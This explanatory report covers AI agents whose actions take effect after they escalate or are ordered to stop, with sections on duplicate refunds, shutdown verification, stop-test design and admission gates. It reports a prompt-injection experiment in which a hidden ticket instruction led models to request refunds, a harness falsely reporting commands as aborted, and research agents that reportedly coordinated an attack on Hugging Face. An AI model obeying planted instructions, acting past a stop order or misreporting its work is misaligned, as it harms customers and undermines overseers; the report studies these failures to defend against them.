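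The verifier also has to account for messages between systems. One company might report that its outgoing queue is empty just before it sends a message, and another might report an empty incoming queue just before the message arrives. Both reports are correct, but the message can still cause a payment. The verifier therefore checks by ID that each message sent has been accepted, refused or allowed to expire under an enforced deadline. If it compared only totals, it could overlook a missing message because a duplicate would cancel it out.

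Some work has more than one source of permission. Suppose a helper settles refunds for both the support agent (root A) and the finance department (root B). If either permission is enough for a task, which Zhu and Wang write as {A}, {B}, the helper can continue it under B when A ends, but only after a new authorisation decision for exactly the same remaining work. Relabelling the task without that decision would let it keep running despite the shutdown. If the task needs both permissions, written {A, B}, it ends when A does. Stopping the whole helper would also stop refunds unrelated to the support agent.

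### Permissions that expire

A lease is a permission that ends at a set time unless someone renews it. If an agent has to renew its lease regularly, stopping the agent also ends its permission a few minutes later. In Lu's example, a missing signal has the opposite effect and starts a task. *Airlock* also uses leases, and the software on each computer ends tasks still running when the lease expires.

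Zhu and Wang accept an expired lease as evidence about one part of the system, but not as proof that all work has ended. Suppose the support agent's lease expires at 18:03. If the payment service checked the lease when the request arrived at 17:58 and doesn't check it again, it can still pay the refund at 18:07. The lease prevents this only if the service checks it when it pays. The lease also has to cover any credentials the agent passed on, because a helper's token may expire later.

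### Quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate

The verifier's result is always one of three outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every listed system has a fence, every earlier action and message is accounted for, and no further action can use the retired permission | The payment service has a fence and has reported which refunds it accepted before it |
| Not quiescent | The evidence identifies work that is still open, or an action that got past the shutdown | A refund request is still waiting in the worker's queue |
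| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, outdated or contradictory, and the verifier knows of no specific open work | The payment service doesn't answer, or can't install a fence |

If the verifier has evidence of an open request and is also missing a report from another system, it returns "not quiescent", because reporting only the uncertainty would hide the known problem. Only new evidence can change either of the two negative results. The passage of time or an agent's claim to have stopped is not enough to change them to "quiescent".

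A system can be quiescent even if something has already gone wrong. Suppose that, in the original overnight example, the payment service installs its fence at 18:05, after paying the refunds requested at 17:59 and 18:02. The customer keeps $240, which is one refund too many. The fence blocks the original request at 18:07 and the replay at 03:00. It also blocks the nightly job, provided the pending refund still carries the support agent's permission and the finance department hasn't authorised it separately. The verifier could then correctly report quiescence despite the extra refund.

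Zhu and Wang prove that the procedure never wrongly reports quiescence, but the proof assumes that the list of systems is complete and that every listed system enforces its fence correctly. If nobody has registered the nightly job's route to the payment service, for example, the verifier can report quiescence while the job can still make payments.

A version of the procedure was tested on 17 prepared cases. In each case comparing the controls, a worker program had already scheduled an action before anyone intervened. The action still took effect in the two cases that used only a confirmed cancellation and in the one that retired the root without a fence. A fence blocked the action in both comparison cases that used one. It also worked after a restart and when a second program was working from outdated information. The two cases with missing evidence correctly ended as indeterminate.

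All 17 cases produced the expected result, and a separately written checker rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified. These tests check whether the program follows its own rules. They ran locally with harmless test records and without a real payment company, so they don't show whether existing providers could support the procedure.

The lack of that support is the main obstacle in practice. Zhu and Wang prove that if a system offers neither a complete list of its open work nor a fence, no outside observer can always tell whether the old permission is still usable. A shop whose payment company offers only a cancel button would have to treat the refund as indeterminate, even after the company confirms the cancellation.

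## Why do residual actions matter most for payments and records?

If it is unclear whether an action went through, the damage it can do depends on what happens if it runs twice and whether anyone can undo it. Reading a customer's balance twice changes nothing, and setting an address to 14 Elm Street twice has the same result as setting it once. But subtracting $120 twice from a $600 balance leaves $360 instead of $480.

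| Action | Effect of a repeat | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Read a balance | None | Nothing to undo |
| Set an address | None, unless someone has changed the address in the meantime | Write the correct address again |
| Subtract $120 from a customer's store credit | The customer loses another $120 | Add it back, since the shop keeps the account |
| Send an e-mail | The customer gets a second e-mail | Send a correction |
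| Send an instant payment of $120 | Another $120 leaves the shop's account | Ask the recipient's bank, which may refuse |

The last column matters even if no action is repeated. If an agent escalates because it doubts that a customer is entitled to a refund, and the refund goes out anyway, the first payment is already a mistake.

In Li's experiment, the risk of duplicates depended heavily on the type of action. When a failure hid a completed, late or partial action, the six strongest models caused a duplicate in 1.5% of runs if the action accepted an idempotency key, and far more often if it was non-idempotent and had no key. Idempotent actions caused no duplicates, because repeating them has no further effect.

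Developers can sometimes make a harmful repeat harmless. Instead of "subtract $120", the agent could send "set the balance to $480", which gives the same result however often it runs. This is safe only while nothing else changes the balance. If the customer spends $50 between the first run and the second, the balance should be $430, but the repeat sets it back to $480.

### Getting a payment back

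FedNow, a service of the US Federal Reserve, moves money between banks within seconds at any hour. *The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E, and Instant Payment Services* (Benton, 2025) lists payments through FedNow and the privately owned RTP network as irrevocable. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022), the recipient's bank must credit the money immediately after accepting the payment. The bank can ask for more time if it has reason to believe the recipient isn't entitled to the money, but a second $120 payment from a shop is unlikely to look suspicious.

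If the shop has paid a refund twice this way, its bank can ask for the money back. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) describe the process:

1. The shop's bank sends a return request, which it should do within 60 days of the payment.
2. The customer's bank should respond by midnight on the next business day. It can agree to return all or part of the money, refuse, or announce an investigation, which should take no more than ten business days.
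3. If the customer's bank agrees, it returns the money as a new payment. If it refuses, the process ends.

A duplicate payment sent at 17:58 on a Friday can therefore reach the customer within seconds, while the first response to a return request isn't due until midnight on Monday, and even that deadline is only strongly recommended.

The law gives the shop limited help. The New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025) reproduces the state's version of Article 4A, a model law on bank transfers that FedNow uses in a federal version. In New York's version, a sender can cancel a payment order if it notifies the bank in time for the bank to act before accepting the order. After the recipient's bank has accepted, the sender can cancel only unauthorised orders and a few kinds of mistake, including duplicates. Even then, the bank has to agree unless the payment system's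 rules allow cancellation without its agreement. The sender also owes the bank any resulting losses and expenses, including legal fees, unless they have agreed otherwise. Those costs could easily exceed a $120 refund.

Benton explains that US consumer law can require a bank to refund its own customer for an unauthorised transfer or certain errors, even if the bank can't reverse the payment. Only consumers have this right, so a shop that has refunded someone twice can't rely on it.

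Consumers don't always get their money back either. *DRN-6278482*, a UK Financial Ombudsman Service decision that doesn't mention AI, concerns a customer of the bank Chase who said a system error had made him pay twice. An investigator found that Chase had done everything it could to reclaim the money, and the ombudsman rejected the complaint.

### When the wait for a human outlasts the key

If a payment service deletes an idempotency key before a human has decided, a retry can pay again even though the key is correct:

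1. At 17:58 on Friday, the harness requests the $120 refund with a key based on the return number. The request times out, and the agent escalates.
2. At 18:07, the original request goes through. Nobody updates the ticket.
3. At 17:58 on Saturday, the key is 24 hours old, and the payment service deletes it.
4. At 09:00 on Monday, an employee reads that the refund timed out and approves a retry. The harness sends the same key. The service doesn't recognise it and pays another $120.

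The residual action is the one at 18:07, which made the employee's reasonable decision wrong. The payment on Monday isn't a residual action, because a human approved it.

According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, the older version of its interface, API v1, keeps keys for at least 24 hours and can remove them after that. A retry on Monday might therefore still be safe, but the shop can't count on it. The newer version keeps keys for 30 days, according to Stripe's *API v2 overview*. Lead Bank, a US bank, keeps them for 48 hours. Nuvei, a payment company, treats a repeated key as a new request after fifteen minutes, according to its *Idempotency support*.

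The table shows whether each key would still work at 09:00 after a payment attempt at 17:58. A long weekend here includes a public holiday on Monday.

| Service | Key lasts | Next morning (15 hours) | Monday (63 hours) | After a long weekend (87 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuvei | 15 minutes | No | No | No |
| Stripe, API v1 | At least 24 hours | Yes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Lead Bank | 48 hours | Yes | No | No |
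| Stripe, API v2 | 30 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A shop can't always switch to the longer period, because Stripe's two versions offer different functions, and most existing functions are in v1.

A retry can also go wrong while the key still works. A refund may have gone through even though Stripe returns the same saved server error to every retry. An employee who keeps seeing that error could conclude that the refund failed and send it again with a new key, which could pay the customer twice. Stripe tells developers not to use a new key until they know what happened to the first request.

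If a request still has no clear result after 24 hours, Stripe advises against retrying it with either the old key or a new one. The shop should look up the payment, check the original request and any notifications about it, and contact Stripe if the result is still unclear. Stripe also recommends storing the shop's own identifier when creating a payment or other object. If the refund carries the return number, the employee can search for that number on Monday and find the payment from Friday. The ticket would also need to show the time of the first attempt so the employee can tell whether a retry is still safe.

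### An old write undoes a correction

Setting an address twice is harmless only if nobody changes it in between. Suppose the customer with the broken chair has moved to 14 Elm Street, but the agent enters 41 Elm Street. The write succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost, so a copy of the request stays in a queue to be retried. The next morning, an employee notices the mistake and corrects it. The queued request then runs and restores the wrong address, and the replacement chair goes to a stranger.

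A version check can prevent this. The database gives each customer record a version number and raises it by one with every change. To change a record, a program has to submit the version number it last read, and the database rejects the change if that number is out of date.

| Time | Event | Address afterwards | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:50 | The agent reads the record | 12 Oak Street | 7 |
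| 17:58 | The agent's write takes effect, but the reply gets lost | 41 Elm Street | 8 |
| 09:05 | An employee corrects the address | 14 Elm Street | 9 |
| 09:10, without a version check | The queued copy overwrites the correction | 41 Elm Street | 10 |
| 09:10, with a version check | The database refuses the queued copy | 14 Elm Street | 9 |

In a typical database, the agent's write would look like this:

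`UPDATE customers SET address = '41 Elm Street', version = 8 WHERE id = 512 AND version = 7`

At 17:58, the record has version 7, so the command works. By 09:10, no record with this customer number has version 7, so the same command changes nothing. The database has to compare the version and write the address in a single step. If the harness first read the version and then sent an ordinary write, an employee could make a correction in between.

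The check fails if the harness responds to every refusal by reading the new version number and resending the old address, because the second attempt would overwrite the correction. The version number only shows whether the record has changed since the program read it. Someone has to decide which address is right, and in this case the employee already has.

A key would also have stopped the queued copy, because the database had already carried out a request with the same key. But if the agent's write had never reached the database on the first evening, the copy at 09:10 would have been the first request with that key, and the database would have accepted it. Only the version check detects that the employee's correction is more recent.

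A version check also protects only the system that performs it. The shop's database can prevent the same return from being marked as refunded twice, but it can't recall a payment that another company has already made.

### Why these actions look normal in the logs

A residual refund usually passes the same checks as any other refund. The agent's credential was valid, the order existed and the amount was right for a broken chair. The payment log shows a successful $120 refund at 18:07. Someone would have to compare that entry with the ticketing system to find out that the agent had handed over the case nine minutes earlier, and the payment company normally can't access that system. The payment on Monday looks even more legitimate because an employee approved it. In the address example, the log shows three valid changes by authorised users.

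Even two refunds of $120 look normal unless the log shows which return each one was for.

Checking the final result can also miss a duplicate, as it would have in most of the invoice runs by Mansoor and colleagues. Li therefore counts how often each required action took effect during the run (*x*) and how many of those effects remain at the end (*ℓ*). If an agent charges a customer $120 twice and then refunds one charge, *x* = 2 and *ℓ* = 1. The final state is correct because one charge remains, but Li still counts a duplicate, since "a refunded double charge was still charged". The customer may have been without the extra $120 for several days and missed another payment as a result.

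Customers are likely to complain about a duplicate charge, but they have less reason to report a duplicate refund and may not notice it. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5985880* describes a technical error at American Express, again with no mention of AI. The company credited a customer's annual cashback of £219.78 twice in April 2025. The customer said he only learned of this in August, when the company told him it would take the money back in September. American Express could recover the money because it was in an account the company managed. For a FedNow payment, the 60 days for a return request would have passed by August.

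### Has an AI agent paid someone twice?

There appears to be no publicly documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI agent paid or refunded the same amount twice, though companies and trade groups have warned of such errors. TechRound reports that the Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, expects agents to overwhelm payment dispute systems if they repeatedly make mistakes such as ordering the same product twice, but the association doesn't cite a case where this happened.

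Duplicate refunds occur in ordinary payment software. Pingoru's *Worldline incident* (2026), a page on an outage-tracking service, records that the payment company Worldline issued duplicate refunds in February 2026 and resolved the problem after about a day. Nothing on the page connects the incident to an AI agent.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that agents rarely pay twice. A company might not notice a duplicate that looks like a normal refund, and it has little reason to publish one it finds. The experiments by Li and by Mansoor and colleagues show that agents can duplicate payments and records in simulations, but nobody has published figures from real shops.

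### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In a precedent from automated trading, a US broker lost over $460 million because its software kept repeating orders it had already completed. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened.

Knight used a program called SMARS to carry out its customers' orders. SMARS received a "parent" order, for example to buy 1,000 shares, and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to trading venues until it had bought them all. An old function in SMARS, called Power Peg, had counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

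In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on its SMARS servers, but a technician missed one of the eight and nobody checked the work. The new code reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. When customers' orders arrived with this setting on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which no longer counted completed trades and so kept sending child orders.

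Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the orders were complete, but SMARS didn't receive this information. Similarly, an AI agent's harness can still list a refund as unpaid after the payment service has issued it.

Knight's staff could have found the problem earlier. From about 08:01, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails concerned other orders, for trading before the market opened, but the same faulty installation had caused the errors. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before trading started at 09:30, so, like tickets in an unread queue, they didn't change what the software did next.

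Once trading began, senior employees saw unusually large positions building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly trace the source because the account held positions from several sources. The monitoring program relied on people to watch it and couldn't block orders. While the technology team looked for the cause, SMARS kept trading. The team then removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

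Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, the SEC (2013) announced. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The comparison with AI agents is limited because Knight's software had no language model and didn't hand over a decision and then continue. SMARS also generated new child orders rather than retrying old ones after a timeout, so a filter for repeated requests might not have caught them. The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, a check that would have revealed the excess even if each order looked valid.

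Knight had also lost money less than a year earlier because of outdated data. In October 2011, it used test data for a weekend disaster recovery exercise. One of its trading desks kept using that data to generate price quotes when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system responsible and added a check of the test data to its checklist for future exercises. According to the SEC, it didn't consider more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, and it had no way to test whether they were relying on stale data.

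## How do evaluators test for residual actions?

A shop may never notice a residual refund in ordinary use, because it looks like any other refund in a payment log. Evaluators can instead create the situation by giving an agent a problem that it has to hand to a human, leaving some of its work unfinished, and recording what takes effect while nobody answers. At least two families of benchmarks for customer-service agents are unsuitable for this because their simulated customers leave at the handoff.

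### Benchmarks that end at the handoff

In τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Khan used, a language model plays the customer. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds tasks in which the customer also has tools, for example to switch off a phone's airplane mode. Its simulated customer must write a special marker when the agent transfers the conversation. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) includes the same instruction, along with markers for a finished task and for a scenario with too little information. Those two markers end the conversation, so the transfer marker presumably does too.

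*EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, explicitly allows the simulated caller to hang up once the agent has initiated a transfer to a live agent or reported an error in processing the request. A leftover refund could still go through after either event.

Keeping the conversation open wouldn't be enough to test for delayed effects. In the formal model that Barres and colleagues use, the simulated world changes only when the agent or the customer acts, and only one of them acts per turn. To simulate a refund that takes effect nine minutes after the request, evaluators would have to add a clock and a delayed payment service.

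The scoring would also need to change. One τ²-bench check tests whether every expected tool call occurred somewhere in the run, so a run with two refunds passes just as a run with one does. A check of the final database could catch the second refund, but only if the refund happened before the run ended.

These benchmarks were designed to measure whether agents solve customers' problems, so it is reasonable for them to end at a transfer. Their designers also know that an early ending can distort a result. *τ^τ-Bench* warns its simulated customer that agreeing to an action doesn't complete it, because the agent still needs a turn to carry it out. The warning helps prevent actions that the evaluator wants to count from being cut off, but an early ending also hides unwanted actions.

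### A test that continues after the ticket

A suitable test for the broken chair could go like this:

1. Plant a trigger that demands escalation. The shop's policy tells the agent to hand over any refund that the payment service hasn't confirmed, and not to request it again.
2. Leave other work pending. The confirmation e-mail is in a queue, a helper agent is working on the return, and the nightly job is switched on.
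3. Inject a fault. A test version of the payment service pays the refund but drops the reply. In other runs it pays late or never pays, and the agent receives the same timeout each time.
4. Keep the environment running after the agent files its ticket, including the harness, the queues and the scheduled jobs.
5. Give no human reply. In some runs the customer asks for news, because a new message can prompt the model to try again.
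6. Compare the effect log, a record that the receiving systems keep of what took effect and in what order, with the ticket and the agent's final message.

The policy in the first step has to be explicit. If the agent only had to use good judgement, a second refund request might be defensible, and the evaluators would argue about the policy. Each piece of pending work also needs its own label so that evaluators can trace an effect to the queue, the helper or the model.

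Evaluators have to take the effect log from the receiving systems because the harness's own count can be wrong. Joshi put a relay between a harness and its model provider that reported an overload on every request. The harness sent 18 requests in six bursts of three. Its display never got beyond "2 of 10" because the count restarted with each burst, and its log recorded a failure "after 3 attempts". Those were requests to a language model, but a harness could miscount refunds in the same way.

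A simulated customer can also spoil a test by making mistakes. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made errors in 40% of conversations in τ-bench's shop tasks, and critical errors in 12%. In their own telephone-support tasks, where the customer's tools limit what it can do, the rates were 16% and 6%. A test for residual actions has little need for a language model to play the customer, because a script can send the question in the same words at 18:02 in every run.

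Before trusting a clean result, evaluators should check that the test can fail. Joshi plants small mistakes in a copy of the harness, such as swapping the order of two results, and confirms that the tests catch them. For residual actions, an evaluator could plant a script that issues a refund five minutes after the ticket is filed. If the test still passes, it ends too early or reads the wrong log.

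### What to measure

It takes more than one measure to describe what happens after an escalation. The table applies five to the original overnight example, in which the customer received five refunds and an e-mail after the 17:58 ticket.

| Measure | Definition | Overnight example |
|---|---|---|
| Effects after escalation | Everything the run causes between the ticket and a human's decision | 6 |
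| Duplicates per intended action | Effects beyond the first, divided by the number of intended actions | 2 |
| Repeats of the triggering action | New requests by the model for the action that led to the escalation | 1 |
| Time to the last effect | Time from the ticket to the last effect that the run causes | 9 hours 2 minutes |
| False stops | Share of runs with no reason to stop in which the agent or harness stops anyway | Needs separate runs |

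If a run has *n* intended actions and action *i* takes effect *xᵢ* times, the number of duplicates per intended action is:

D = (1/n) × Σ max(0, xᵢ − 1)

The overnight run had two intended actions, the refund and the e-mail. The refund took effect five times and the e-mail once, so D = (4 + 0)/2 = 2. The e-mail still counts as an effect after escalation, even though it isn't a duplicate.

The average number of effects per run can hide how the harm is distributed. In a hundred runs, ten effects in a single run and one effect in each of ten runs both average 0.1 per run, so evaluators should also report the share of runs with at least one effect. Some effects after the agent files a ticket are harmless or even useful, such as a message telling the customer that a colleague will be in touch. Evaluators should list these before the test, because afterwards it is tempting to excuse whatever happened.

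Only the model's own repeats of the triggering action count, not resends by a client library. In the example, only the request at 18:02 counts. To find repeats, evaluators should match requests by return number, because the model may reword them.

Evaluators need to measure false stops because a harness that halted every run at the first step would score perfectly on the other four measures. They do this by running the same task without the fault, where the agent should issue the refund and finish.

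### Why a count of commands can mislead

The simplest test of whether an agent has stopped is to count its commands after the stop order, as Munirathinam did in the health-check experiment. With refunds, this count can be too high or too low.

| What happens after the stop order | New commands | New refunds or e-mails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent removes the confirmation e-mail from the queue and reports | 1 | 0 |
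| The agent looks up the refund so that its report is accurate | 1 | 0 |
| The agent does nothing, but its earlier refund request goes through | 0 | 1 |
| The agent requests the refund again | 1 | 1 |

A test that allows no further commands would fail the agent in the first two rows, even though the agent prevented a residual action in one of them. The same test would pass the agent in the third row, where the customer still gets the money. If the order forbade every command, evaluators should record that the agent disobeyed it, but as a different finding from a second refund.

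The count also depends on where evaluators measure it. At the payment service, a resend by a client library looks like a new command, so a model that has stopped completely can seem to carry on. A request the model made just before the order to stop may also arrive just after it.

An agent can also run no further commands because it had none left, so evaluators need control runs without a stop order, like Munirathinam's.

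### Stopping a harness at every phase

Whether a stop works can depend on what the harness is doing at that moment. Khan's probes test one control at a time. Joshi proposes a test that stops the same harness in six different phases:

- before it sends a request to the model
- while the model's reply is arriving
- while an approval request is open
- during a slow hook (a script that a developer has attached to the run)
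- while a tool is running
- during the wait before a retry

The test replaces the model with a scripted provider, a program that returns prepared replies. The provider holds the request open so that the stop arrives in the intended phase. After each stop, the test checks that no new tool or model request starts and that no child process (a program started by the harness or one of its tools) is still running. It also checks that the harness gives the model an accurate account of every unfinished call and exits cleanly.

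Joshi repeats the approval and hook phases thirty times because they are prone to races, where the result depends on which of two nearly simultaneous events happens first. Suppose an operator stops the run while the question "Allow this refund?" is on the screen, and a colleague clicks "Allow" a moment later. If the harness hasn't withdrawn the question, the click issues the refund.

Timestamps are too coarse to judge such cases. If the log records both the stop and the start of the refund tool at 17:58:04.120, evaluators can't tell which came first. A test that treats every tie as "after the stop" will sometimes fail a harness that behaved correctly. Joshi therefore numbers the events as they occur. If the stop is event 211 and the tool start is event 210, the tool started before the stop. The numbering works only within one log, because sequence numbers from two companies' logs can't be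 compared.

Joshi's own harness failed the stop item on the checklist. In three runs, Joshi interrupted a 30-second command after about four seconds. The harness immediately reported that the command was "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and had its effect all three times. No new model request followed, so a test that checked only for new requests would have passed the harness.

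A time limit had the same problem in a single run. The harness reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command finished its work and held up the run for 45 seconds. Killing the harness worked better than asking it to stop. In three such runs, the command ended with the harness.

Joshi found that in 15 of 88 runs, processes started by tools were still alive one second after the harness exited. A surviving process isn't necessarily harmful, and Joshi didn't measure how long these lasted. An evaluator can follow up on each one in the effect log.

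The results come from one private application in a mode without a user at the screen, so they can't show how common such failures are in other harnesses. Joshi hasn't published the test programs, but the method is easy to copy. People do press the stop button; over about three weeks of one person's use, the harness logged 40 runs that the user had stopped and 320 that finished.

### Repeating the same fault after a fix

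When a test finds a residual action, the developer needs to know whether a repair works. A second run with a new random fault can't settle this, because the run might pass only because the fault was milder. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, describe an open-source program that repeats exactly the same fault:

1. The agent does the task with its real tools, and the program saves every tool response.
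2. The agent does the task again. The program returns the saved responses but changes one of them, for example into a timeout.
3. The developer adds a repair, and the agent faces the same changed response a third time. The program confirms the repair if the agent now passes every check that it failed in the second run.

The program finds a saved response by the tool's name, the details of the request and the position of the call. If the agent takes a different path and makes a call with no saved response, the call goes to the real tool. A refund tool could pay out real money both on the first run and on any such later call, so the developer needs a test version of the payment service.

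Mazumder and Lia prepared 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve types of fault, including tool errors, outdated data and malicious instructions hidden in a tool's response. The best of five agents passed 105 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Most failures were silent, with the agent confidently using a wrong response. Fixed rules decide whether a run passes, and a language model only adds labels describing the agent's behavior.

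One result shows why these scores don't measure residual actions. Adding retries raised the weakest agent's success rate with timeout errors from as low as 30% to 100%. Retrying works well for a tool that looks up a share price, but if a refund has already gone out, retrying can pay the customer twice and still count as a success.

A developer could adapt the method by having the test service issue the refund before it hides the reply, and adding a check on the effect log. The services would also have to keep running after the agent finishes. The third run could then show whether the repair prevents the second refund or only makes the agent's report look better.

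### How long to watch

A test can miss a residual action simply by ending too soon. Suppose a client library makes up to six attempts at a request, gives each one 60 seconds, and waits 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds between them. If no attempt receives an answer, the schedule looks like this:

| Attempt | Starts at | Times out at | Wait before the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 60 s | 1 s |
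| 2 | 61 s | 121 s | 2 s |
| 3 | 123 s | 183 s | 4 s |
| 4 | 187 s | 247 s | 8 s |
| 5 | 255 s | 315 s | 16 s |
| 6 | 331 s | 391 s | None |

The six attempts take 60 seconds each and the waits add 31, for a total of 391 seconds, or about six and a half minutes. An evaluator who watches for one minute after the first request sees no retries, because the first retry starts at 61 seconds. If the agent escalates at 30 seconds and the evaluator watches for one minute from then, the evaluator sees one retry and misses four.

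The library gives up after 391 seconds, but the payment service may still carry out the last attempt later. If a queue worker runs the whole job three times, the library's schedule takes 3 × 391 = 1,173 seconds, almost 20 minutes, not counting the worker's own waits.

The observation window therefore has to cover the full retry schedule plus the longest delay at the receiving service, include the next run of every scheduled job, and last as long as a ticket might wait for a human. For the broken chair, that means at least until 09:00, about 15 hours after the ticket. A six-hour test ending at midnight would have recorded only three of the five refunds. A restart has no fixed time, so evaluators have to trigger one themselves.

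Evaluators shouldn't rely on what the harness displays to decide how long to watch. During the simulated overload, Joshi's harness showed a deadline of ten minutes but gave up after about 260 seconds. When the provider didn't respond, the harness showed nothing for 300 seconds, and an evaluator who watched only that long could have concluded that it had stopped. It then tried to reconnect and was still running when Joshi ended the test at 1,000 seconds.

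Simulating time lets evaluators test long windows quickly. Joshi replaces the harness's clock and timers with artificial ones, so that minutes of retries take milliseconds. Every part of the test has to use the same artificial clock, or a nightly job that still follows the real clock won't run before the test ends. Joshi also found that an artificial clock had hidden a real wait in the installed application, so at least a few runs should use real time.

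An empty log at the end of the window shows that nothing happened during it. To prove that no action can still occur, evaluators need the kind of evidence that Zhu and Wang's verifier collects.

### How many runs

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If each run independently causes a residual action with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level:

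p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger numbers of runs, this is close to 3/*n*. The last column of the table assumes a company with 1,000 escalations a day.

| Clean runs | Highest compatible rate | Affected escalations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 632 |
| 10 | 26% | 259 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

Thirty clean runs are thus compatible with a residual action in nearly one in ten escalations. They rule out a failure that happens most of the time, but a company that issues refunds should want stronger evidence. The same arithmetic applies to repairs. If an agent passes all ten of AgentCheck's scenarios for a fault type after a repair, and those scenarios are a fair sample, it could still fail in up to 26% of similar cases.

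The number of repeats matters when testing for race conditions. One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi never found the cause. If the true failure rate was 10%, three runs would miss the problem 73% of the time, and thirty would miss it 4% of the time. If the rate was 1%, even thirty runs would miss it 74% of the time.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, and repeats of one scenario often aren't. A fixed program with no model calls or race conditions gives the same result every time, so repeating it adds no information. Running one refund task 300 times with a live model measures that task well but doesn't show what the agent does after a failed address change. It is usually better to spread the runs over different tasks, faults and stopping points, and to repeat each combination often enough to expose race conditions.

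Evaluators need a separate sample to measure false stops. A harness with no false stops in 30 control runs could still halt up to 9.5% of legitimate refunds, which might cost the shop more than an occasional duplicate refund.

### Stand-down drills for groups of agents

Tests of single agents can miss what agents do together. The opinion article in Homeland Security Newswire proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and have stopped acting. It says the drill must be run while the agents are working as a team. Its main example is a group of OpenAI agents that shared a message board and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards, so they are a poor guide to how a shop's agents behave. But an evaluator who had tested each agent alone would have had no reason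 to look for a message board.

The article proposes the drill but reports no results from one. The drill's two conditions have to be tested separately, because either can hold without the other. A refund may still be in the payment company's queue after an agent loses its access, and an agent that has stopped acting may still hold a working access token. After the order, the evaluators could make a harmless request with each agent's token, which should be refused, and keep the effect log open for the full window.

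They should also vary who receives the order. In some runs it would go to the whole group, and in others it would go only to the support agent while its helper and the backup program keep working. The second version would show whether another agent picks up the unpaid refund.

A drill on the shop's live systems would interrupt real refunds, so most organisations would probably run it on a copy. The copy contains only the programs that somebody remembered to include, and in the broken-chair case the other department's nightly job is the one most likely to be missing.

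## How can residual actions be limited?

An admission gate limits residual actions by checking each action just before it takes effect. The gate is a separate program from the agent framework, so it can stop a refund even if the framework has wrongly started the refund tool. Khan built a gate called SoundGate and connected it to all six frameworks in the study.

A developer puts a wrapper around every tool that changes something. Before the tool acts, the wrapper sends the gate the ID of the run, a key that identifies the action, and a note of whether the action needs approval. The gate then applies these rules in order:

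1. If someone has cancelled the run, the gate refuses the action.
2. If the gate has already released an action with the same run ID and key, it refuses the new one as a duplicate.
3. If a human has rejected the action, the gate refuses it however often the agent asks again.
4. If the action needs approval, the gate holds it until a human decides.
5. Otherwise, the gate releases the action and the tool carries it out.

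A hold affects only the action being held, so other branches of the run can continue to look up orders or write text. Cancelling the run discards any actions the gate is holding for it.

The gate records that it released an action, but not whether the action succeeded. If a refund request gets lost on its way to the payment service, the gate will still block a retry as a duplicate, and the customer gets nothing until a person steps in. For refunds, this is usually better than paying twice, because a customer who is missing $120 will complain and the shop can still pay.

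SoundGate also keeps a separate record for each run, so that unrelated runs can use the same key. If a second agent takes over the return under a new run ID, the gate will release the refund again. The shop therefore still needs a key that the payment service recognises.

### Why the check comes just before the effect

Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has only the three options already mentioned: let other actions run during an approval pause, make them wait, or check each one just before it takes effect. Suppose a refund that needs approval and an e-mail are in the same step. The framework can't receive an answer until the step has ended and another program has shown the question to a person, so the e-mail goes out during the pause unless something delays it. If the framework's own schedule delays it, every other action in the step has to wait too. The only alternative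 is an admission gate, a component outside the schedule that holds the e-mail until there is a decision.

The maintainers of a framework could also build the gate into it, and the argument doesn't rule this out. Khan prefers an external gate because a company that uses several frameworks can add one without waiting for each framework to change.

Running actions one at a time is also a reasonable choice for many companies. The agent can still look up several orders in parallel, and a customer won't notice if the confirmation e-mail goes out a second after the refund. The gate is more useful where many independent actions have to run at once, or where retries and cancelled tools are also a problem.

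### What the gate did in tests

Khan repeated the experiment with live models and sent every action through SoundGate. No action took effect during the approval pause in any of 1,200 runs. Without the gate, actions took effect during the pause in 215 runs, so the gate made a difference only in those. It also let no actions through in 300 runs with LlamaIndex and 300 with LangGraph.js.

In another experiment, a customer's ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund. Across four models, 121 of 400 runs requested the refund together with harmless lookups. GPT-4o did so in 95 of its 100 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. Without the gate, all 121 refunds went out during the pause, whereas none did with it. The gate doesn't detect manipulation, so the refund will still go out if a person approves it.

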